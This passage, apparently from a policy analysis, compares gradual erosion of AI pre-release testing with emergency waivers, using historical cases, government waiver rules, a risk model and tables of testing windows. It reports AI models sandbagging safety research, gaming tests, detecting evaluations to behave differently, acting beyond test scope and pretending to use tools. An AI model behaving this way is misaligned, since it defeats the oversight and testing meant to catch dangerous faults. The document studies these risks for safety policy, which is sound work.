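The same problem affects much of the research on accidents. Suppose investigators find that nine out of ten organisations that had a disaster had gradually loosened their rules beforehand. If nine out of ten organisations that stayed safe had also loosened theirs, loosening would not help predict which ones will fail. Rasmussen's own work suggests that departures from rules are extremely common. He wrote that people practically never follow rules to the letter, and that even nuclear plant operators modify their instructions. He also noted that after an accident it is easy to find someone who broke a formal rule by following established practice.

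With hindsight, investigators start from the part that failed and trace its history backwards, so they naturally find a line of decisions leading to the accident. At one point NASA had 978 items on the shuttle whose failure could be fatal. Many must also have had a history of worrying tests and accepted risks, but almost none destroyed a shuttle. Someone who had read all 978 files in 1985 might not have picked out the O-rings, and the decisions about them would have looked much more scattered than they do now.

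One way to reduce the problem is to look at a whole set of records without selecting the item that later failed. In a study that Sedlar and colleagues describe, Dillon and three colleagues did something like this by mapping the anomalies that NASA reported on shuttle missions before and after both accidents. The number tended to fall over time, and Dillon and her colleagues thought NASA had probably stopped reporting some problems because it had come to see them as normal. The number would also fall if engineers were fixing the problems, so the counts need to be checked against what was actually wrong with the vehicles.

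The selection problem matters less for claims about how a particular decision was made. Before *Challenger*, officials recorded that they accepted new damage because it was within past experience. Those documents are good evidence that earlier flights affected the standard, whatever happened at other organisations. To estimate how dangerous this kind of reasoning usually is, researchers would need to follow many organisations, starting before anyone knew the outcomes.

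### Rules that people were right to loosen

Some departures from a rule make work better without making it more dangerous. The people who write a procedure cannot foresee every situation, and they often write it for one task when workers have to do several at once. Rasmussen mentioned that civil servants can go on strike by working according to the rules. He also thought it might be safer to work close to a boundary that people understood than to demand a very large margin, which people under pressure would erode in unpredictable ways.

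This creates a problem for some definitions of drift. *Reduction of Normalization of Deviation (NoD) Using a Socio-Technical Systems Approach* (Xu et al., 2024) defines it as a process in which departures from "correct or proper" decisions, behaviour or conditions become the accepted norm. Under this definition, a safe improvement can't count as drift, because the old rule was not correct. The word can be used this way, but then anyone who uses it first has to show that the old rule was right, not just that people no longer follow it.

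The theory can also become impossible to refute. If a company loosens a rule and then has an accident, that seems to confirm the theory, but if it has none, a believer can always say the accident is still to come. A fair test needs to measure protection by something other than accidents, such as the share of planted faults that inspectors find or how a part performs above its normal load.

The reason people give for relaxing a rule helps show whether the change is safe. An engineer who relaxes an inspection rule after measuring how deep a crack can safely become has learned much more about the safe limit than one who relaxes it because no crack has caused an accident yet, especially if there have been only a few dozen trials. The second engineer may still be right, but that would be mostly luck.

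### Change in short bursts

Research on business strategy offers a different challenge to the idea of gradual drift. In *Organizational Transformation as Punctuated Equilibrium*, Romanelli and Tushman (1994) studied the histories of American minicomputer makers to see when each company fundamentally changed its strategy, structure and internal distribution of power. In the large majority of cases, these changes happened quickly and across most of the company at once. Small changes did not build up into a transformation. Major changes in the business environment and a new chief executive made a transformation more likely.

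Slow erosion of safety testing would hardly appear in Romanelli and Tushman's data, because their study measured much larger changes in strategy, structure and who holds power. A company can shorten its safety testing by three days without changing any of these. The study would justify looking for new leaders and sudden shocks instead of slow erosion only if safety practice changes in the same way as whole organisations. Small changes in strategy may fail to add up because they go in different directions, whereas production pressure tends to push changes in testing the same way. A safeguard can also stop working long before the organisation around it has been transformed, as when NASA accepted more and more O-ring damage while its formal launch reviews stayed largely in place.

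The finding probably applies better to formal safety arrangements, such as who can stop a launch and who employs the inspectors. NASA reorganised the shuttle programme soon after *Challenger*, and in 1996 it handed most operations to a single contractor. Both were large changes with specific dates, and smaller changes in what people accepted as normal took place between them.

Vaughan describes a common explanation that reforms fade after an accident because people pay close attention at first, then return to their old habits under the stress of daily work. She says it is impossible to know how far this was true of NASA, since budget decisions by the White House and Congress also undid some of the reforms. If both processes operate, safety effort would rise steeply after each disaster and decline slowly until the next.

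Testing can also drop suddenly without an emergency suspension. A new chief executive might permanently abolish a test to save money when there is no crisis. The weeks spent on testing would fall as sharply as in an emergency, so we can't tell from the drop alone which happened.

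## How an emergency waiver works, and when it becomes routine

An AI company that wants to release a model without its usual tests can ignore its release gate or grant a waiver. The waiver is safer because it leaves a signed record and doesn't change the written standard. But the record doesn't prevent the company from repeating the exception. Before the *Challenger* accident, one NASA manager waived his own launch constraint six times. Whether waivers stay rare depends mostly on details that someone has to settle before the emergency.

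### The parts of a waiver

In the earlier example, someone has to declare an emergency before the company can skip its eight weeks of testing to help defenders during a cyberattack. If the executive in charge of the release can do that alone, ordinary deadlines will start to count as emergencies. A rival's new model might count too, as it could under the clause OpenAI adopted in 2025.

Someone else should then decide whether the emergency justifies skipping tests. American law on medicines separates these roles by having the health secretary declare that circumstances justify emergency use and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decide which products to authorise. In March 2020 the FDA authorised the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for some hospital patients with covid-19, on weak evidence. It revoked the authorisation eleven weeks later, after trials suggested that the drug did not help.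 The authorisation was a poor decision, but it did little lasting damage to the standard because researchers kept running the trials.

The waiver also has to list the tests it sets aside. If the chief executive simply orders staff to release the model quickly, they will probably drop whatever takes longest, which is often the tests of behaviour over long tasks. Those tests are among the most useful for finding misalignment. If only vetted defenders get access, a narrower waiver could postpone the trial of whether novices can use the model to make biological weapons and keep every check for sabotage and deception.

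The company has to make up for the missing evidence. It might run a one-week version of the tests, watch the model's actions closely and prepare to withdraw it. Withdrawal works for a model on the company's own servers but not for one that other people have downloaded. Without such measures, the only evidence will be whether something went wrong, which is a poor way to tell if a model is misaligned.

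A waiver with no end date lasts until someone makes the effort to end it. A waiver with a short term can also last a long time if it is easy to renew. Suppose each term is 30 days and officials renew the waiver nine times out of ten. The exception will then last 30 / (1 − 0.9) = 300 days on average.

Finally, someone who didn't grant the waiver should review it. The reviewer would learn the most by running the skipped tests on the model already in use. If the tests reveal a serious fault, the company learns what harm the waiver could have caused. If they reveal nothing after several waivers, that is some evidence that the normal tests are longer than they need to be, and the company can shorten them openly.

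### Deciding under threat

When people use a waiver rule, they are usually more frightened than when they wrote it. The best-known account of how organisations behave under threat is *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (1981), by Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton. They reviewed existing research on individuals, groups and organisations, and thought they saw similar reactions in all three. Under threat, people consult fewer sources of information and rely more on what they already believe. Decisions move to fewer and more senior people, and the organisation falls back on the response it has practised most.

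This can work well if the threat resembles earlier ones. In an unfamiliar crisis, the practised response may be wrong, and the people in charge have cut themselves off from those who could tell them so.

Threat-rigidity theory suggests that a few executives at an AI company would decide on a waiver without hearing from the testers who know what the skipped tests usually catch. The theory is less useful for predicting whether they would grant it, because threat should reinforce the company's existing habits. It should push the company towards testing if it usually responds to trouble by testing more, and towards shipping if it usually ships quickly.

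Evidence for the theory is mixed. Much of the research Staw and his colleagues reviewed was on individuals under stress, and they extended it to organisations partly by analogy. In *Group Decision Making under Threat* (1985), Deborah Gladstein and Nora Reilly tested the theory on groups playing a business simulation. Threatened groups used less information, as the theory predicts, but control did not become more concentrated. The threat in a business game is mild, so a real crisis might still concentrate control.

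Paul 't Hart, Uriel Rosenthal and Alexander Kouzmin disputed the part about control more directly in *Crisis Decision Making* (1993), arguing that centralisation is only one of several things that happen in crises. Sometimes local staff take over because their superiors are too far away or too slow, and sometimes nobody decides anything.

The rigidity theory predicts that a threatened company will cling to its routines, but Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory (1979) suggests that it might try something new and dangerous, because people who face a certain loss will often gamble to avoid it. Clark Gilbert's *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia* (2005), a study of newspapers facing digital competition, partly reconciles the two. Feeling strongly threatened led newspapers to invest in digital ventures, but also to run those ventures by their old routines. An AI company could likewise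 respond to a rival by spending heavily on a new kind of model and still test it with a procedure designed for the old kind.

The claim about information has better support than the claim about control and is easier to act on. A company could require whoever signs a waiver to hear from the staff who would have run the skipped tests, and to attach their objections to the waiver. Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, heard no such objections before *Challenger*'s launch.

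### The waiver powers that governments already have

Four sets of government rules already contain waivers that apply to AI. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), governs American autonomous weapons. The same department, now called the Department of War, issued an AI strategy memorandum in January 2026. American civilian agencies follow memo M-25-21, the Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The European Union's waiver is in Article 46 of its AI Act.

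| Rule | What officials can set aside | Who decides | Grounds | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Most of the senior review of autonomous weapons | Deputy Secretary of Defense | Urgent military need | None set |
| Defence AI strategy | Any requirement that is not in a statute | A monthly Barrier Removal Board | Obstacles to fast use of AI | None set |
| M-25-21 | Minimum safeguards for high-impact AI | The agency's chief AI officer | More risk overall, or a serious obstacle to critical work | None fixed, but the officer may revoke it |
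| Article 46 | Completing a conformity assessment before use | A national market surveillance authority | Exceptional reasons such as public security or protecting life | While the assessment continues |

None of these lets an official excuse a company from testing a frontier model before releasing it to the public. Officials in the United States hardly need such a power, because companies set most of the testing rules themselves and can waive or rewrite them.

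#### Autonomous weapons

Under the 2023 text of Directive 3000.09, three senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve them again before fielding. These approvals apply to a frontier model only when it is a component of such a weapon. The Deputy Secretary can waive them for urgent need, but not the legal review, and judges both whether the need is urgent and whether it justifies an exception. Human Rights Watch (2023) counts the waiver among the directive's significant loopholes.

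Officials may never have needed the waiver. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told the news site Breaking Defense (2023) that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. The site reasoned that either no project had the features that trigger the review, or any project that did had received a waiver. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, took the absence of applicants as a sign of how demanding the review was, with eleven extra requirements and signatures from some of the department's most senior officials.

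If developers avoided weapons that would need the review, the requirement was working even though no weapon was reviewed, but it wasn't working if officials had granted waivers. The public record can't settle which explanation is right, but a rule requiring officials to report waivers could. AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, lists a provision requiring the Secretary of Defense to notify Congress within 30 days of any waiver under the directive and give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration.

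Even that would miss weapons that officials decided the directive did not cover. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes widespread disagreement about what "autonomous weapon" means. A project manager who can describe a weapon as outside the definition needs neither a review nor a waiver, much as NASA's managers avoided both by classifying foam loss as an "action".

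In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The memorandum also contains a more carefully limited waiver for supplier contracts. It requires national security agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policy, but according to Small Wars Journal (2026), exceptions can last up to a year and agencies must report them to two of the president's advisers.

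#### The 2026 defence AI strategy

The January strategy goes furthest in treating tests as something to waive. It lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate. It tells them to weigh risks "as if we were at war" and to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The department is to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release, which leaves its own testers about a month unless a company gives them earlier access.

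The board can't waive statutes, so it can't waive the operational tests that Congress requires for major weapons programmes. But a commercial language model for office work or battle planning is unlikely to be a major weapons programme, and most of the checks on it are department policy. Directive 3000.09 is also policy, so on a literal reading the board could waive parts of it too.

The strategy lacks several parts of a good waiver. It does not require anyone to declare an emergency, because it assumes a race that will last for "the foreseeable future". The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering sets up the board and also receives monthly reports on the projects' progress, which must include measures of deployment speed. But nothing in the strategy requires the board to count its waivers, publish them or say what evidence replaced the missing tests, so outsiders have no routine way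 to learn how often it has granted waivers.

The argument for the strategy is serious. Soldiers may die because a useful system arrived late, and slow approval can keep old, insecure software in use. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth describes barriers such as testing rules as operational risks, and some of them surely are. That is a reason to find out which tests do more harm than good, but a standing board that removes obstacles month after month will not find out unless it keeps track of what the tests would have caught.

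This is hard to call an emergency suspension, although it uses the language of war. A single dated memorandum authorised it, but the tests would disappear one waiver at a time, and there is no crisis whose end would bring them back.

#### Civilian agencies

M-25-21 applies when a federal agency uses AI in ways that seriously affect people's rights or safety, such as deciding on benefits. It requires testing before use, along with other safeguards. The memo covers a frontier model only when an agency uses it this way, and it does not apply to national security systems.

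Its waiver is much better designed than the defence board's. The chief AI officer has to assess the risk of the specific system in its specific setting and put the decision in writing. According to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the agency must also publish the waiver, track it centrally and report it to the White House budget office. The waiver's main weakness is that the officer works for the agency that wants the system. Publication partly makes up for this, because outsiders can count the waivers and notice when an agency keeps renewing one.

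#### Article 46 of the EU AI Act

The European waiver, under Article 46, covers "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes some uses of AI in policing, hiring and infrastructure. The general-purpose models behind chatbots fall under other articles, so the waiver would not excuse OpenAI or Anthropic from testing them.

activeMind.legal's *Article 46* reproduces the text. An authority may allow a specific system into use in its own country for a limited period while the conformity assessment, the formal check against the Act's requirements, is still under way. The authority must be satisfied that the system meets the requirements, and it has to inform the European Commission and the other member states, which can object. In a very urgent case, police or civil protection services may use the system first and ask afterwards. If the authority then refuses, they must stop at once and discard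 everything the system produced.

The most useful feature of Article 46 is that the exception lasts only while the normal assessment is going on, and those responsible must complete that assessment "without undue delay". A company therefore can't renew the exception indefinitely by pointing out that the danger continues.

Nobody has much need of this power yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. The start date moved from August 2026 to December 2027 for one group, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for another. The delay was for practical reasons, mainly that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The regulation did not change Article 46, the emergency clause, which can delay the checks for only one system at a time. An ordinary amendment delayed them for every high-risk system by at least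 a year.

### A fixed wait with a narrow exception

In November 2026 Anna Wang, who posts as annawang, proposed a rule for frontier models that includes an emergency exception. A developer would send an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies one exact version of the model. The developer could then use that version only for safety testing until a set number of days, initially ten, had passed. Wang would let developers keep training the model in the meantime, because she thought a rule that stopped training would encourage them to submit fewer versions for testing.

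The rule would apply once any version of a model was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. A company that wrongly claimed its model was exempt would pay a penalty. A fixed number of calendar days makes the wait hard to erode gradually, since a manager can't shorten it even slightly without visibly breaking the rule. However, it doesn't determine what testers do during the wait.

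In an emergency, the auditor could let the developer use one named version early to respond to one specific incident. The legislature or standards body would have to confirm or revoke the permission within a set period. In Wang's example, a harmful model is already causing damage, and its developer has just trained a patched version that could counter it.

This divides most parts of a waiver among different people. The company can request one, but the auditor decides and another body reviews the decision. The next version needs a new request, so repeated exceptions would show up as a growing list of hashes. Because the waiver covers only one incident, the company also can't quietly use the model for everyday research.

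The example also shows the exception's main dangers. The patched model would probably come from the same team and similar training data as the harmful one, so it could share the fault that caused the damage. An auditor would need to ask for at least a quick test for that fault. Incidents can also last a long time. If a campaign of cyberattacks went on for a year, permission to respond to it would allow the model to be used for that whole year, unless the reviewing body set an end date.

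How often companies would ask for exceptions depends on how much waiting sets them back. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), supports speed limits on AI-driven AI research and proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for their own research. Anthropic has committed to 14 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect of such waits with a model of how AI speeds up its own development. In their model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays were this short because researchers could keep using the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse.

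A four-month wait is well worth it for society if the tests are any good. But a company whose rivals do not have to wait could lose its lead, so it would have a strong reason to look for emergencies that justify a waiver. A wait that binds every developer should produce fewer waiver requests than one that a company adopts alone.

### Expired certificates in Japan

In June 2017 the American destroyer *Fitzgerald* collided with a container ship off Japan, and seven sailors died. In August the *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore, killing ten. Both ships were based in Yokosuka, Japan. Navy crews have to pass tests of skills such as seamanship and air warfare, and each certificate expires after a limited time.

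*Navy Readiness*, GAO's testimony to Congress that September, reported that 37 per cent of these certificates for the cruisers and destroyers based in Japan had expired, up from 7 per cent in early 2015. More than two-thirds of the expired certificates were at least five months out of date, so missed appointments alone can't explain the lapses.

The Navy kept the requirement and still considered training as important as before. But ships in Japan were in such demand that their schedules contained no dedicated training periods, and crews had to train "on the margins" of other work. When certificates ran out, commanders could submit a plan for managing the risk, and superiors approved it so that the ship could sail. Each approval made sense if the alternative was to leave a patrol short of a ship. However, the busy schedule that made one certificate lapse would make the next one lapse too,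 so the exceptions multiplied.

These plans had some parts of a proper waiver, including a named ship, a signature and a description of substitute precautions. They lacked a reliable way to return to the standard, because retraining required time in port that the ship's superiors had already given to operations. The Navy cancelled the plans after the collisions. Its *Strategic Readiness Review* (2017) described what had happened across the fleet as "normalization of deviation", a version of Vaughan's phrase.

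The figures do not prove that expired certificates caused the collisions. The Navy's investigators attributed them to poor seamanship and bad decisions aboard both ships, and a crew with valid certificates could have made the same mistakes. The figures also cover only two points in time. But GAO had described the lack of training periods in a May 2015 report, two years before the fatal collisions. Its choice of ships was not based on the crashes, so the case avoids some of the hindsight that affects most accident research.

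### The same emergency every year

American pesticide law has an exemption that includes nearly every part of an emergency waiver. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) normally has to register a pesticide for each crop before farmers can use it there. A state can ask for an exemption if it faces what the regulations call an "urgent, non-routine situation". The EPA assesses the risk itself and then decides whether to grant the exemption. The usual kind expires within a year, and the state must then report on what happened.

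Some of these exemptions have nevertheless become annual. In 2015 a federal court cancelled the registration of sulfoxaflor, an insecticide, because the EPA lacked adequate evidence about its effects on bees. The EPA registered it again in 2016 for fewer crops, leaving out cotton and sorghum, but states kept getting emergency exemptions for those two crops. The Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group that opposes the pesticide, reported that the EPA had approved exemptions in eleven states in 2019 by June of that year. Ten of those states had received approvals for at least four years in a row, and five for at least six.

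The need may have been real each time. A pest that destroys a crop one summer can return the next, and farmers without a good alternative lose money every year. In July 2019 the EPA registered sulfoxaflor for cotton and sorghum, so one could see the exemptions as a stopgap until the EPA made its regular decision. But farmers had already been spraying it for years on crops that the ordinary procedure had left out, under a procedure meant for unusual events.

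An expiry date did not prevent this, because each renewal depended on whether the pest was still a problem, and it usually was. Since 2006 the EPA has also let states renew some exemptions by certifying that the emergency continues, without repeating the whole application. This saves unnecessary paperwork, but it makes last year's exemption the starting point for this year's.

GAO had told Congress as early as 1991 that repeat exemptions created a potential for abuse. The EPA has a rule against endless renewal. If nobody has applied for full registration after three years of exemptions (five for some minor crops), the agency presumes that the applicants are not making reasonable progress, which counts against another renewal. Like Article 46, the rule addresses the missing approval as well as the emergency. But filing an application is enough to avoid the presumption, and an application can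 stay pending for a long time.

In 2018 the EPA's inspector general found that the agency's pesticide office had no measure of how well the exemptions protected health and the environment. Although the agency could count exemptions and process them quickly, it could not show whether they had done harm. An AI developer that renewed a waiver every few months would have the same problem unless it later ran the tests it had skipped.

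## Which pattern lets more dangerous models through

A waiver removes all the protection that testing gives one release, while erosion removes some of that protection from many releases. Neither of two well-known scenarios of how AI could go wrong is mainly about how long a company tests its models, although one includes a dramatic vote that resembles a waiver and the other a gradual decline that resembles erosion.

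### A vote and a slow slide

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company called OpenBrain that uses each AI model to help build the next one. By September 2027 it relies on Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Then an older model finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its performance on some safety research, as if it had been deliberately doing the research badly. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 until they have done more tests. Other staff answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

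In one ending, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 inside the company, with some retraining that makes the warning signs go away. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's interests, and in 2030 AI kills nearly everyone. In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4, catch them contradicting one another and shut the model down.

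Like an emergency suspension, the vote has a date, a small group responsible and an urgent reason. But the committee keeps Agent-4 in use while the safety team investigates, without waiving any required test.

The scenario also contains several signs of gradual erosion. Outside testers get a smaller model, Agent-3-mini, only a week before its release. OpenBrain has agreed to show its models to the UK AI Security Institute before deployment, but it defines deployment as external, so the institute never sees the models that matter most. When the committee later gives the next model more power, it is reassured partly because "nothing bad has happened since" its earlier decision. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe much of the scenario as guesswork and think it very plausible that a real company would not have caught Agent-4 at all.

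The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a slower failure in *What failure looks like* (2019). He expects AI to make people much better at achieving whatever they can measure, which may not be what they want. For example, police could reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints. For a while, people would notice such problems and improve the measures, but eventually the system would become too complicated for them to correct. Christiano thinks there may be no "discrete point" when everyone recognises that things have gone wrong.

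In Christiano's essay, humans lose control of AI systems without anyone shortening a test or weakening a release gate. He worries that an AI system seeking influence would try to pass any test of whether it seems nice, so a careless test could favour the systems best at gaming it. A company could keep an eight-week test for decades and still have this problem. Christiano expects the final loss of control to come during a crisis such as a war or a serious cyberattack. The crisis would do this by setting off a chain of failures in automated systems, without anyone waiving a test.

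### Ten releases with a fading test or a missing one

To compare the two patterns, suppose testers need two weeks on average to find a serious fault, and that their chance of finding it is the same every day until they do. A test of *t* weeks then misses the fault with probability e^(−t/2), which is 61 per cent for one week and 1.8 per cent for eight. Suppose also that 2 per cent of models have such a fault and that the company makes ten releases.

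The formula is reasonable for a single fault. If a failure appears in a share *p* of test runs, then *n* independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls in the same way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of a test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. At that rate, ten runs would all miss the failure about 10% of the time, and twenty runs less than 1% of the time.

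In the table, one company cuts its test by 20 per cent at each release. The other runs the full test on nine models and skips it for the tenth.

| Release | Weeks of testing, erosion | Chance of missing a fault | Weeks of testing, one waiver | Chance of missing a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 0.018 | 8 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 0.041 | 8 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 0.077 | 8 | 0.018 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 0.129 | 8 | 0.018 |
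| 5 | 3.3 | 0.194 | 8 | 0.018 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 0.270 | 8 | 0.018 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 0.350 | 8 | 0.018 |
| 8 | 1.7 | 0.432 | 8 | 0.018 |
| 9 | 1.3 | 0.511 | 8 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.585 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | | 2.61 | | 1.16 |
| Expected dangerous releases (sum × 0.02) | | 0.052 | | 0.023 |

Erosion lets through more than twice as many dangerous models as the single waiver. Ten full tests would let through only 0.004. Erosion is slightly less harmful than one skipped test over the first seven releases, but becomes more harmful at the eighth. The most harmful cut also comes at the eighth release, when the company cuts three days from a two-week test and raises the chance of missing a fault by eight percentage points.

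The company would probably not notice the added risk. Even with all these cuts, there is about a 95 per cent chance that none of the ten releases is dangerous. Ten safe releases would be weak evidence of safety, as were the space shuttle's 24 safe flights before the Challenger disaster.

The result changes if the emergency involves an unusually dangerous model. That is quite likely, because a company may want a waiver precisely when its new model can do something no earlier model could. Let the tenth model be ten times likelier to have a serious fault, so that its risk is 20 per cent:

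Erosion: 0.02 × 2.02 + 0.20 × 0.585 = 0.157

One waiver: 0.02 × 0.165 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.203

The waiver is now worse. The two patterns do equal harm when the tenth model is about 4.5 times as likely as the others to be dangerous.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The next table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row, which changes two. The waiver always applies to the tenth release.

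| Change | Dangerous releases, erosion | Dangerous releases, one waiver |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 0.023 |
| Each cut is 10 per cent, not 20 | 0.019 | 0.023 |
| Faults take four weeks to find on average, not two | 0.093 | 0.044 |
| Half the faults take half a week on average, half take eight weeks | 0.069 | 0.053 |
| Testers work 10 per cent faster at each release | 0.025 | 0.021 |
| No test can find half the faults | 0.126 | 0.112 |
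| Risk rises steadily, to ten times its first level by the tenth release | 0.320 | 0.211 |
| The tenth model alone is ten times riskier, but the waiver keeps one week of tests | 0.157 | 0.125 |

The size of the cuts matters greatly. At 10 per cent per release, erosion is slightly less harmful than one waiver over ten releases, but it would become more harmful at the eleventh.

Which pattern is worse also depends on how danger grows from one model to the next. A waiver is worse when one model is suddenly far more dangerous than the rest. If risk instead climbs steadily to the same level, erosion is worse, because the company whose testing has eroded also releases several poorly tested models that are nearly as dangerous as the tenth.

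The last row is the most useful for anyone writing a waiver rule. Keeping just one week of tests cuts the waiver's harm by more than a third and makes it less harmful than erosion, even for a model ten times riskier than usual. By its tenth release, the eroding company also tests for only about a week, and it has already run eight other weakened tests.

#### Common faults and rare ones

Real models have many possible faults, some much easier to find than others. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, using about 5,000 recorded sessions of AI coding agents in which they identified 538 kinds of failure. They repeatedly drew sessions at random and tracked the chance that the next one would contain a new kind of failure. That chance started at around 15 per cent and fell slowly to below 10 per cent.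 Their method needed about 3,000 sessions on average to certify that it was below 10 per cent.

A single exponential curve therefore overstates the benefit of long tests. Testers find the common faults early and then spend most of their time looking for rare ones. This makes the first few days of testing more valuable than the simple formula implies, and skipping them more harmful. When the calculation includes faults that are quick to find and faults that are slow to find, the waiver becomes the more harmful pattern once the tenth model is about 2.5 times riskier than the others, rather than 4.5 times.

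#### Faults that longer tests would not find

Some faults are too rare for any practical test to catch reliably. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A test of a million conversations would have about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. Li and colleagues add that sampling cannot put a limit on expected harm if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited damage.

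Santos-Grueiro (2026) argues in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that no finite set of behavioural tests can distinguish a well-behaved model from one that detects cues that it is being tested, behaves identically in every test, and behaves badly elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model to comply fully when a prompt openly signalled a test and less reliably when the signal was only implied. This shows that such a model can exist, but not that companies are releasing them. The argument also covers only behavioural tests, so examining a model's internal workings might still reveal the difference.

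If tests can't find half of all serious faults, even ten full tests let through 0.102 dangerous models on average, almost as many as one waiver or a long erosion. Finding a better kind of test would matter much more than the choice between the two patterns. The break-even point stays at 4.5-fold because the undetectable faults get through equally often under both patterns.

Nobody knows the true share. Anthropic judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2. However, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gave little idea of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

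#### Better tests and harder targets

If testers became 25 per cent faster with each release, they would exactly make up for the 20 per cent cuts. Even a 10 per cent gain in speed would remove most of the difference between the two patterns.

Such improvements do happen. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write the next reply. For kinds of bad behaviour whose frequency changed substantially after release, this method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for an older test built from prompts that had previously caused trouble. Replayed conversations are also much harder for a model to recognise as a test.

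But faults can also become harder to find. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the institute's experts took about 40 times longer to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules, in one model generation than in an earlier one. The time rose from minutes to several hours. The stronger safeguards slow attackers too, but they also mean that testers can cover less in a fixed number of days.

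#### Testing late

After a visible waiver, the company knows which model it didn't test and can test it late. If it starts the full eight weeks of testing on the day of release, it will find 98 per cent of the faults it could have found before release. It will find them after an average of just under two weeks of use. A company whose testing is eroding could also retest its models, but it has no particular reason to, because it thinks it has already tested them.

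Late checks can correct serious mistakes. Williams and colleagues rerun their measurements on real conversations after a release. Before seeing the results for GPT-5.4, they predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations it would use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction.

This advantage depends on people noticing the fault once the model is in use and being able to undo the harm. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The harm may also happen inside the company. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from mid-2026, argues that a model that automates AI research will shape its successors' goals, so a check that applies only before public release may come too late. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 and its copies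 make a year's worth of progress in AI methods every week. At that pace, two weeks of untested use would be long enough for a misaligned model to influence its successor, and withdrawing the first model would not fix the second.

For such models, each of the ten "releases" in the calculation has to mean the first use by the company's own staff. These releases are also not independent, because a fault missed in one model can pass to the next. Early misses therefore do more harm than the table suggests, whichever pattern causes them.

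#### Harm and frequency

The calculation compares how much harm each pattern does when it occurs, but doesn't estimate how often either occurs. Under the original assumptions, erosion over ten releases lets through 0.048 more dangerous models than full testing would, and a waiver lets through 0.020 more. Waivers would therefore do more total harm only if companies waived more than about 2.4 tests for every ten-release decline.

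## How much testing recent AI models received

The comparison between gradual erosion and a single waiver used invented testing times. Real ones are harder to find because AI companies seldom publish how long their own staff test a model. More is known about external testers, because they or the company often say when they got access. Michael Chen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* (2026) collects these dates from testers' reports and system cards, the documents in which companies describe how they tested a model. An AI model did the research and Chen spot-checked it, so the list may contain errors. METR's own pages confirm two of the entries. It received an early version of GPT-4.5 one week before that model's release, and GPT-5 four weeks before release.

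### Testing times by model

The table lists the dated cases since September 2024 and the main models of late 2026. The last column gives each period in working days, ignoring most public holidays.

| Release | Model | External tester | Time before release | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2024 | o1-mini | METR | 12 days | 8 |
| Sept 2024 | o1-preview | METR | 6 days | 5 |
| Feb 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR | About a week | 5 |
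| Feb 2025 | GPT-4.5 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| Apr 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | METR | 15 days (OpenAI's figure) or three weeks (METR's) | 11–15 |
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | METR | Three weeks of testing; access four weeks before release | 15–20 |
| Sept 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Less than a week | Under 5 |
| Nov 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | Two weeks | 10 |
| Nov 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | 6 |
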